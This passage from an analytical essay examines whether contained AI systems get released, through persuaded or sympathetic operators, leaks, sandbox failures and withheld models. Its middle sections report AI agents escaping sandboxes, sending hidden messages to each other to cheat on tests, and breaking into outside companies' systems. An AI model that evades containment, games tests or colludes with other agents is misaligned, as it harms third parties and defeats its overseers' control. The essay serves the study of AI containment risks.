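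Developers can also train models not to manipulate people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AIs could talk people into believing conspiracy theories, but that an instruction to use only accurate information made them much worse at it. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. These safeguards help against people who misuse an AI, but developers who are containing an AI because they don't trust its training can't rely on them.

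Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of the conspiracy arguments. A persuaded operator may change their mind within a week, as Tuxedage's gatekeeper apparently did, but that is too late if they could publish the weights the same day. This is a strong argument for making operators wait, and talk to somebody who hasn't been talking to the AI, before they can do anything irreversible.

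### Sympathy for the AI

Unlike operators who are persuaded in other ways, an operator who feels sorry for an AI may want to free it without being mistaken about any fact. Evidence that an AI is dangerous should change the mind of somebody who thought it was safe, but it does not rebut the view that imprisoning the AI is wrong.

The best-known case is from 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing whether a chatbot system called LaMDA used discriminatory language. After long conversations with it about religion, rights and its fear of being turned off, he concluded that it was sentient. He told Google's managers, who disagreed, and then tried to find LaMDA a lawyer. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He published an edited transcript of the conversations, and Google fired him that July.

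LaMDA was far weaker than today's models, and few researchers thought Lemoine was right. So a tester can take an AI's side even if the AI isn't very intelligent and isn't trying to escape. But Lemoine isn't known to have tried to copy or free the model. He complained to his managers and went to the press, which is what employees with a moral objection usually do. An employee who believes an AI is suffering can also ask for it to be treated better rather than released.

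Users can also become attached to AIs. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some describing the loss of a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. The users were asking to keep using GPT-4o, not to set it free, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen. But affection for the model helped reverse the company's decision.

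The reader convinced by pinkgothic's log argued that an AI only needs to seem sentient and not obviously evil for somebody to let it out. This is plausible if thousands of people talk to the AI and any of them can free it, but much less plausible if only a dozen talk to it and releasing it takes two of them. Both would have to feel strongly enough to break the rules, and they would have to find each other. There seems to be no publicly known case of an employee releasing a model for the model's own sake, though until recently few models would have struck anyone as needing rescue.

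The people closest to the strongest models may currently be more frightened than sympathetic, like the worried employees Mills wrote about. But a large company can employ both, and one sympathetic person with enough access may matter more than many frightened colleagues.

### People who pass on access

So far, ordinary leaks have released far more AI than persuaded or sympathetic operators have. In February 2023, Meta announced its LLaMA language models and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on an internet forum for anyone to download, and Meta could not get the copies back.

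The weights of a model from the French developer Mistral also appeared online in January 2024. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked them. The file was a compressed copy of an old model, and Mensch took it well, suggesting only that the person who posted it might credit Mistral.

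Enthusiasm may be one of the most common motives for releasing an AI, although Sotala's list omits it. But neither model was considered especially dangerous, and someone who shares a model because it is fun to use might hesitate to share one that could help to kill people.

Others steal for money or ambition. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages of confidential documents while secretly working on his own technology business in China. The documents described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres and did not include model weights, so the theft released no AI. But it showed that a trusted employee could take valuable secrets from a leading developer for months before anyone stopped him. The stolen documents could also help someone else build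 a comparable system, which matters for the version of the argument about levels of capability.

The closest thing so far to a test with a model its developer considered dangerous came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding security flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Only about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, were supposed to get it, so that they could strengthen their defences first. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online group got access on the day of the announcement and kept using the model regularly.

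Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no sign that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the full extent of the access was still unclear. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

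This was a partial release that Anthropic could reverse. The group could use the model on somebody else's computers, but there is no indication that they had its weights, so "leaked" is misleading. Still, getting access took them less than a day. Anthropic had just announced that the model was too dangerous for general use, but this didn't deter the group. Some people thought the warnings were exaggerated. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called them "fear-based marketing".

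David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 organisations probably had access. Small individual risks do add up across that many people. If 4,000 people each have a one in ten thousand chance per year of sharing their access, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them will within a year. But the group seems to have got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors rather than one of the 40 organisations, so a count of those organisations' users would have missed the person involved. Lindner also said that if a random online group could get access, China must already have it, but that is a guess.

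As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known leak of the weights of a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This is a better record than many people would have predicted after the LLaMA leak, and it suggests that keeping weights on a developer's own servers helps prevent leaks. Mistral's leak is only a weak exception, because the model was old and the company had given copies to its customers.

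A few years without a leak can't rule out a fairly high risk. Suppose three companies have each guarded leading models for four years, which makes 12 company-years without a leak. Even if the chance of a leak were 22% per company per year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

Some thefts may also have gone unreported, because a spy who stole a model's weights would have every reason to keep quiet and the company might never find out. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI developers, the highest of which is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says it is impossible to tell exactly which level each company has reached, but reports that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with the second-lowest.

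## Operator error and the containment failures of 2026

Sotala's list explains why somebody might want to release an AI, but an operator could also release one by accident, such as by leaving an internet connection open. If such mistakes are common enough, a contained AI will get out even if every company resists competitive pressure and every employee is loyal. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies reported containment failures that tested this claim.

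### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software through a service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking so that it could measure the full ability of the models it was testing. It also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run them on these tests.

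The problem had started during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had got onto the internet without permission by 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this around that time, along with messages agents were leaving for one another. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to a hacking test in which agents were probing OpenAI's research network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

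On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, mostly hoping to cheat on the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and took four private collections of code, some internal data, and some passwords and keys. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised messages to help each other cheat that week, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

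Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day, and on 21 July it told the public that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026). By then, agents had been getting onto the internet on and off for eight weeks, and staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the final alarm.

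OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company also built more isolated sandboxes and began monitoring all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

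### One contractor, three developers

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, in three incidents, in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into the systems of a real organisation. Claude was supposed to attack imaginary companies inside a sealed environment run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for developers. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the environment was connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that it wasn't.

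The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until 24 July. In the most serious one, Claude obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful software that 15 real systems ran before the hosting website removed it about an hour later. The first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

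Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the day it found the first suspicious records. In its August follow-up, it admitted that it had relied mostly on a single layer of defence, the settings of the test environment. It now wants testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, tell the model explicitly what it may not touch, and monitor the test as it runs. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

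OpenAI and Meta were affected as well as Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let one of OpenAI's models reach and exploit a real website. Meta reported a similar incident in early August. According to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026), Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Meta's short statement named the cause and promised a full report, but gave little other detail.

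Three rival developers relied on the same contractor to keep their models off the internet, and the contractor failed all three. Even a developer that checked its own sandboxes perfectly would have been exposed to that failure.

In the same week, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations during its tests. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and couldn't use it. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

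### A disputed case in China

The last of the August reports concerned Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which did not run the test. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) attributes the report to Frontier Security, an American firm, and notes that the model was already openly available to developers.

Kimi K3 was supposed to solve hacking problems without outside help, but it found a way onto the internet and looked up the answers. The answers were already public, so it attacked nobody to get them. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*, by the technology writer 衡宇 (2026), describes a dispute over who was at fault. Frontier Security said it had found a flaw in the sandbox, which came from the UK institute's free testing software, and that Kimi K3 lacked the restraint to leave it alone. The institute called the claims about its software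 inaccurate and irresponsible, and blamed the testers' setup. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

Whoever is right, this was a failed test rather than the loss of a contained AI, because anyone could already run Kimi K3 with a full internet connection.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its improvements, an agent working on an information-search task got onto the internet again. It was not supposed to have outside access, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the company published an account five days later, blamed a gap in its network controls, and paused training of its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further.

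Asking a chatbot for help does far less damage than breaking into a company, but this failure is stronger evidence than the July one that containment is hard, because OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its sandboxes. The failure may also have gone further, since Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend.

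### Releases, escapes and their causes

The incidents fall on both sides of the line between release and escape:

| Incident | What people got wrong | Did the model get round a barrier? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Ignored early signs; no monitoring of the tests | Yes | Both |
| Anthropic's three cases | Left the internet connected | No | Release |
| Meta | Left the internet connected | No | Release |
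| UK AI Security Institute | Gave access without clear limits | No | Deliberate partial release |
| Kimi K3 | Disputed | Disputed | Unclear |
| OpenAI in September | Overlooked a gap in network controls | Yes | Escape |

The Hugging Face case began as an escape, since the agents got past barriers that staff believed were working. It became partly a release when people learned about the internet access and didn't close it off. After the rebuild in July, agents escaped again through a weakness that OpenAI didn't know about. But they had this opportunity only because OpenAI had restarted the tests before it understood the first incident.

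The September case is closer to Anthropic's cases than it appears in the table, because staff had overlooked the gap that the agent used. Unlike in those cases, OpenAI had restricted the agent's network access, and the agent found a way around the restriction.

Human error also helps to explain why the models tried so hard. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, and its models had never solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Some may have had no solution, so agents that had learned never to give up looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also unknowingly rewarded some complex cheating while training the main model involved.

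Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating. The model then tended to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Operators can therefore make an escape more likely by training an AI carelessly, as well as by containing it poorly.

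Shutdown was slow, although there is no sign that any model resisted it. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July but did not finish stopping all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. In late August it was still building a tool that would let staff find and halt every test of a given kind across the company.

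These failures required neither pressure from a rival nor a bribed or persuaded insider. They also happened during tests meant to measure how dangerous the models were. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT settings could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the hacking test. Developers remove protections like these to measure a model's full abilities, which is when a working sandbox matters most.

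### Small chances over many runs

Developers run their tests so many times that even a very reliable sandbox can fail. Suppose that each run has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a containment failure. Over ten million runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%, and on average there will be ten. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, the developer would need to reduce the chance per run to about one in a billion.

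The real failure rate may be much higher than one in a million. Anthropic had six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If each run independently carried that risk, at least one failure would be more likely than not after about 16,000 runs.

But runs aren't independent when failures are caused by a mistake in setting up the test. Suppose the ten million runs are split among 1,000 test environments, with 10,000 runs in each. If each environment has a one-in-a-million chance of being connected to the internet by mistake, and every run in such an environment fails, the average failure rate is still one in a million per run. But the chance of any failure at all is now only 0.1%.

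People misconfigure environments much more often than one time in a million. If they misconfigure 1% of them, at least one failure is again almost certain. Still, a developer can check 1,000 environments before using them, and Anthropic now asks its testers to do this. A model that tries something new in each run is much harder to guard against, because the risk grows with the number of runs and with the model's ability. In OpenAI's case, agents also shared what they found with each other, so hundreds could quickly repeat one agent's success.

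### Were the companies in too much of a hurry?

Anthropic comes fairly close to admitting that it rushed, though neither it nor OpenAI blames its rivals for these failures. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". Human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated checks as false alarms. In April the company stopped changing these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the summer's incidents.

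OpenAI said in July that it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", so looser containment had presumably been speeding research up. Faster research would appeal to a company racing its rivals, but also to an impatient company with no rivals.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and former OpenAI contractor, puts more weight on the industry's general standards. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), she calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and points out that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI's models could still reach a service that downloaded software, so their environment was never sealed. On this view, ending the race would not have prevented the incident unless the companies had also adopted stricter practices.

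The pauses are evidence that competition didn't determine all of the companies' decisions. Nolan (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as bitter rivals, yet both interrupted some of their training within weeks of each other. In an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Sam Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". But stopping for a few weeks after a public embarrassment is easier than staying slow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a good sign, but predicts that market pressure will affect how long the caution lasts.

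Competition therefore probably made the failures more likely, though nobody has shown that it caused any of them. The argument for eventual release holds even if it caused none, as long as ordinary carelessness is enough to lead to a release.

### Why a brief breach is not the predicted release

According to the argument, somebody will permanently free a dangerous AI. In these incidents, the closed models reached the internet but kept running on computers that their developers or testers controlled, so they could do nothing more once the developers stopped the runs. Anthropic says that Claude never copied itself out, and that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

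Some of the harm outlasted the breaches, because companies can't make exposed data private again the way they can replace stolen passwords. Kahn reports that since July OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents from before its first repairs. Some affected American and Australian government websites, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. These are serious harms to the people involved, but they fall far short of the catastrophe that the argument is about.

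The 2026 failures give little comfort about a more dangerous AI. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test. They had eleven days between regaining internet access on 8 July and the alarm on 19 July. An AI that wanted to copy its own weights might have spent that time trying to do so. Whether it would have succeeded depends on how well OpenAI had protected the weights.

The risk of permanently losing control of a contained AI depends on both the number of breaches and the chance that each one becomes permanent. If a developer has 50 breaches a year, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a copy of the AI out for good, the chance of a permanent release is about 4.9% a year. It becomes more likely than not after about 14 years. These rates are invented, but they show how a developer could repair almost every failure quickly and still eventually lose control of an AI, unless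 it keeps reducing either number.

Pessimists can point out that both numbers are hard to reduce. An OpenAI employee told Booth that similar incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company, and that it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI might do. The company also doesn't always report its failures. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 18,000 messages that agents had posted on a public website over six weeks. OpenAI then admitted that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company promised rules for disclosing such behaviour. Booth notes that California and New York law didn't require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack, because the harm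 was too small.

The optimistic reading is that companies found these failures, stopped them and learned from them. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records within two days. OpenAI took eight weeks to deal with the first problem, but only five days to detect, investigate and publish the one in September. Anthropic also checked recent internal tests of its unreleased models. It found various mistakes people had made in setting up the sandboxes, but no case of a model using those mistakes to compromise outside systems. The newest of the three models in Anthropic's original incidents stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, although a single example is weak evidence.

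The evidence so far supports the pessimists' view of how often containment fails, though the optimists have a reasonable case about how long failures last. The repairs seem to have made breaches shorter and less harmful, but they didn't prevent the September escape. A faster response could still make a permanent release much less likely, since an AI needs time to find and copy its weights. That only works while the developer has the only copies, and Moonshot had already let anyone download Kimi K3.

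## What happened to systems that were withheld

Even a developer with perfect sandboxes and loyal staff can't stop somebody else from building a similar AI. Several developers have announced a system and then withheld it for safety reasons, and these cases provide some evidence of how long withholding works. The relevant dates in each case are when (if ever) the developer released its own system and when somebody else offered a similar one.

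### GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and Voicebox

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. It published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had copied the model and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On 20 August OpenAI wrote that coordination was difficult but possible, since nobody had yet published a model of that size.

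Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published OpenGPT-2. It was the same size as the full GPT-2, scored similarly on standard language tests and took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train. One person's restraint had made little difference, much as the unilateralist's curse predicts. OpenAI released its own full model on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

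OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had a similar history. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022 but at first gave only a few hundred people access, because it worried about deceptive, violent and sexual pictures. Stability AI officially published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, before OpenAI let anyone sign up for DALL-E 2 on 28 September. Both systems could turn a written description into a convincing picture, though no standard test showed that they were equal. Stable Diffusion was harder to police, since people could run it at home and switch off its filter.

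On 16 June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. Meta kept the model and its code private because of the risk of misuse, and doesn't appear to have released them since. But a startup, ElevenLabs, had offered voice cloning to the public since January, and within days of its launch people were using it to make fake recordings of celebrities saying offensive things. Voicebox may have been better than ElevenLabs' tool, but outsiders couldn't test it.

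### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

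On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations, to give defenders a head start before other developers had similar models. Anthropic did not plan to offer this version to everyone, but hoped to release equally capable models once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It passed risky questions about hacking and biology to another model. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, but only to approved organisations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to mythos.one, an unofficial guide. Anthropic repeated the arrangement with version 5.1 in September and still kept Mythos Preview for its partners, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

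How long other developers took to catch up with Mythos depends on what counts as comparable. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models' hacking skills, lists both models among the largest jumps it has seen, but doesn't claim that they were equal. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by 23 June OpenAI had a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

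These were closed models, so OpenAI could still monitor how people used them. The first downloadable candidate was GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese developer Z.ai published on 16 June. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports second-hand that researchers found it on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. AISI reached the same conclusion from its tests of individual skills, and found GLM-5.2 only as good as a model from November 2025 at long attacks on simulated networks.

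Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is a stronger candidate. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company then published them, though it had acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports.

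In September, Anthropic's researchers concluded that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. By this standard, the lag was about 143 days.

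Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But there is independent evidence that the model can do serious damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The attack cost only about $1,000 in computing.

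Another measure suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up. The research group Epoch AI combines hacking tests into a single score. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

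Both findings could be right, since GLM-5.3 may be able to carry out the kind of attack that worried Anthropic but be worse at it than Mythos Preview. For misuse, whether it can carry out the attack at all seems more important than how it compares, because a criminal only needs a model good enough for the target, and many targets are poorly defended. Withholding the better model may still protect well-defended targets.

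Anthropic had expected others to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, according to algeriatech.news' *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly*. OpenAI took under three months even by the benchmarks of late June, and Z.ai took under five by the standard Anthropic's researchers used. An open-weight model that needed the six to seven months Barry measured would have matched it in October or November, at the early end of Anthropic's forecast.

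The delay still did some good. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted defenders used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix, and the Firefox experiment shows that attackers can learn where to look from a published fix. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities surged in late October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought this was when AI's risks to cybersecurity began to materialise, but also thought that the strain on security teams looked like the system working. The surge doesn't show which models people used, or whether attackers or defenders gained more.

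### Freed, or only equalled?

The table gives the lag from the day a developer announced that it was holding a system back.

| System | Withheld from | Feared use | Did its developer release it? | Comparable system from someone else | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | Fake news, spam | Yes, after 264 days | OpenGPT-2 | 189 days |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 6 April 2022 | Deceptive or explicit images | Open to everyone after 175 days, but not the weights | Stable Diffusion | 138 days |
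| Voicebox (Meta) | 16 June 2023 | Voice impersonation | No | ElevenLabs | None; already available |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | Hacking | No, but a restricted relative after 63 days | GPT-5.5 (closed) | 16 days |
| | | | | GLM-5.3 (downloadable) | About 143 days |
| GLM-5.3 weights (Z.ai) | 14 August 2026 | Hacking | Yes, after about 14 days | Closed rivals such as GPT-5.5-Cyber | None; already available |

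Only GPT-2 and GLM-5.3 were eventually released in full, both by their developers' own choice. As far as anyone knows, nobody has leaked the weights of the other three. (Meta's LLaMA leaked within about a week, but Meta had already offered its weights to researchers.) These cases therefore give little support to the claim that any particular system will get out against its developer's wishes.

These cases give much more support to the claim about levels of capability, since a roughly comparable system existed within seven months in every case. OpenGPT-2, Stable Diffusion and GLM-5.3 were all downloadable, and each appeared 138 to 189 days after the announcement of the system it resembled. With only three cases and a loose definition of "comparable", the narrow range is probably partly luck.

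The release of a comparable system may also have encouraged the original developer to widen access. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model 75 days after OpenGPT-2 came out, and opened DALL-E 2 to everyone 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. But OpenAI had always intended to widen access to both in stages, so it might have done the same without a rival.

For all the systems in the table, the developers mainly feared misuse, and withholding a system does little to prevent misuse once an equally capable one is available. A scammer who can clone a voice with ElevenLabs, for example, has little need for Voicebox. If the danger comes from an AI's own goals, containing it can still help after an equally capable AI is released, because each released AI adds its own chance of disaster.

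### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers rarely announce that they are withholding a system, but much more data exists on how long closed models in general stay ahead of downloadable ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each major open-weight model's release and the first day when a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The other major releases that Raschka lists, going back to 2024, were 71 to 175 days behind.

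The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Most other estimates are longer than Raschka's for Kimi. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability, up from its 2025 estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. For hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It added that it hadn't tried to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

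Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One explanation is that some open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests, deliberately or not. If so, estimates based on public tests understate the lag.

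These lags can also understate the head start a developer gets from withholding a system. Raschka counts from the day the public could use a closed model, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, and an equally capable downloadable model appears four months after the launch, the company has had ten months to prepare defences. Withholding a model might also slow rivals down, because they can't train their own models on its answers. But a rival may secretly have an equally capable model.

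### Releasing a model without one of its dangers

A developer can withhold some of a model's capabilities and release the rest, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. The model might still become fairly good at hacking, because hacking and programming require many of the same skills.

If the developer publishes the weights, other people can also train the model on the material left out of its training data. That should take more work than making a model stop refusing harmful requests, which AISI says is often easy for anyone with the weights. So leaving material out may offer some protection even after an irreversible release, though a determined attacker could probably overcome it.

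Anthropic and OpenAI leave the dangerous ability in the model and control who can use it. Anthropic does this with Fable and Mythos. OpenAI planned a broad release for Astra but initially limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Controlling access lets a company refuse strangers and still help approved users, but only while it has the only copies of the weights.

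### Weaknesses in cryptography

A company may also want to withhold something its AI has discovered. In July, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

The companies handled later discoveries differently from earlier ones. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the public was in no immediate danger and the weaknesses didn't affect the government's newer standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to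 withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that government officials and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them paused.

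Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, supports caution about publishing such discoveries but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

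The joint statement gives her argument some support, since two companies found weaknesses separately. VandeHei reports that Google had made similar progress, to a lesser extent. Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent others from discovering the same mathematical facts. However, it's unclear from the statement whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weaknesses, and both have far more computing power than most groups that might look for them.

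*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) recounts that rumours were also spreading before the companies confirmed anything. Even a vague rumour can help a rival, because knowing that a weakness exists makes searching for it more worthwhile. The official warnings had the same drawback, but they were needed because people won't replace their encryption unless told to.

Restricting the findings makes sense if the secret lasts longer than the switch to new encryption takes. That seems possible for the companies' own systems but is less likely for everyone else's, since many organisations will be slower to switch. Switching also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and hopes to decrypt later.

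### Secrets outside AI

Governments have kept cryptographic discoveries secret before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the method now called RSA, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Three researchers in the United States invented it independently in 1977 and published it. GCHQ didn't reveal Cocks's work until 1997, although keeping it secret had little value once the method was public.

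IBM researchers kept a discovery secret for longer. They knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, but kept quiet at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that makes and breaks codes. Two Israeli researchers published it around 1990. Goldwasser's point holds in both cases, since the discovery did appear elsewhere. But the delays of four and 16 years are much longer than any in the table of AI systems, and long enough to replace a lot of equipment.

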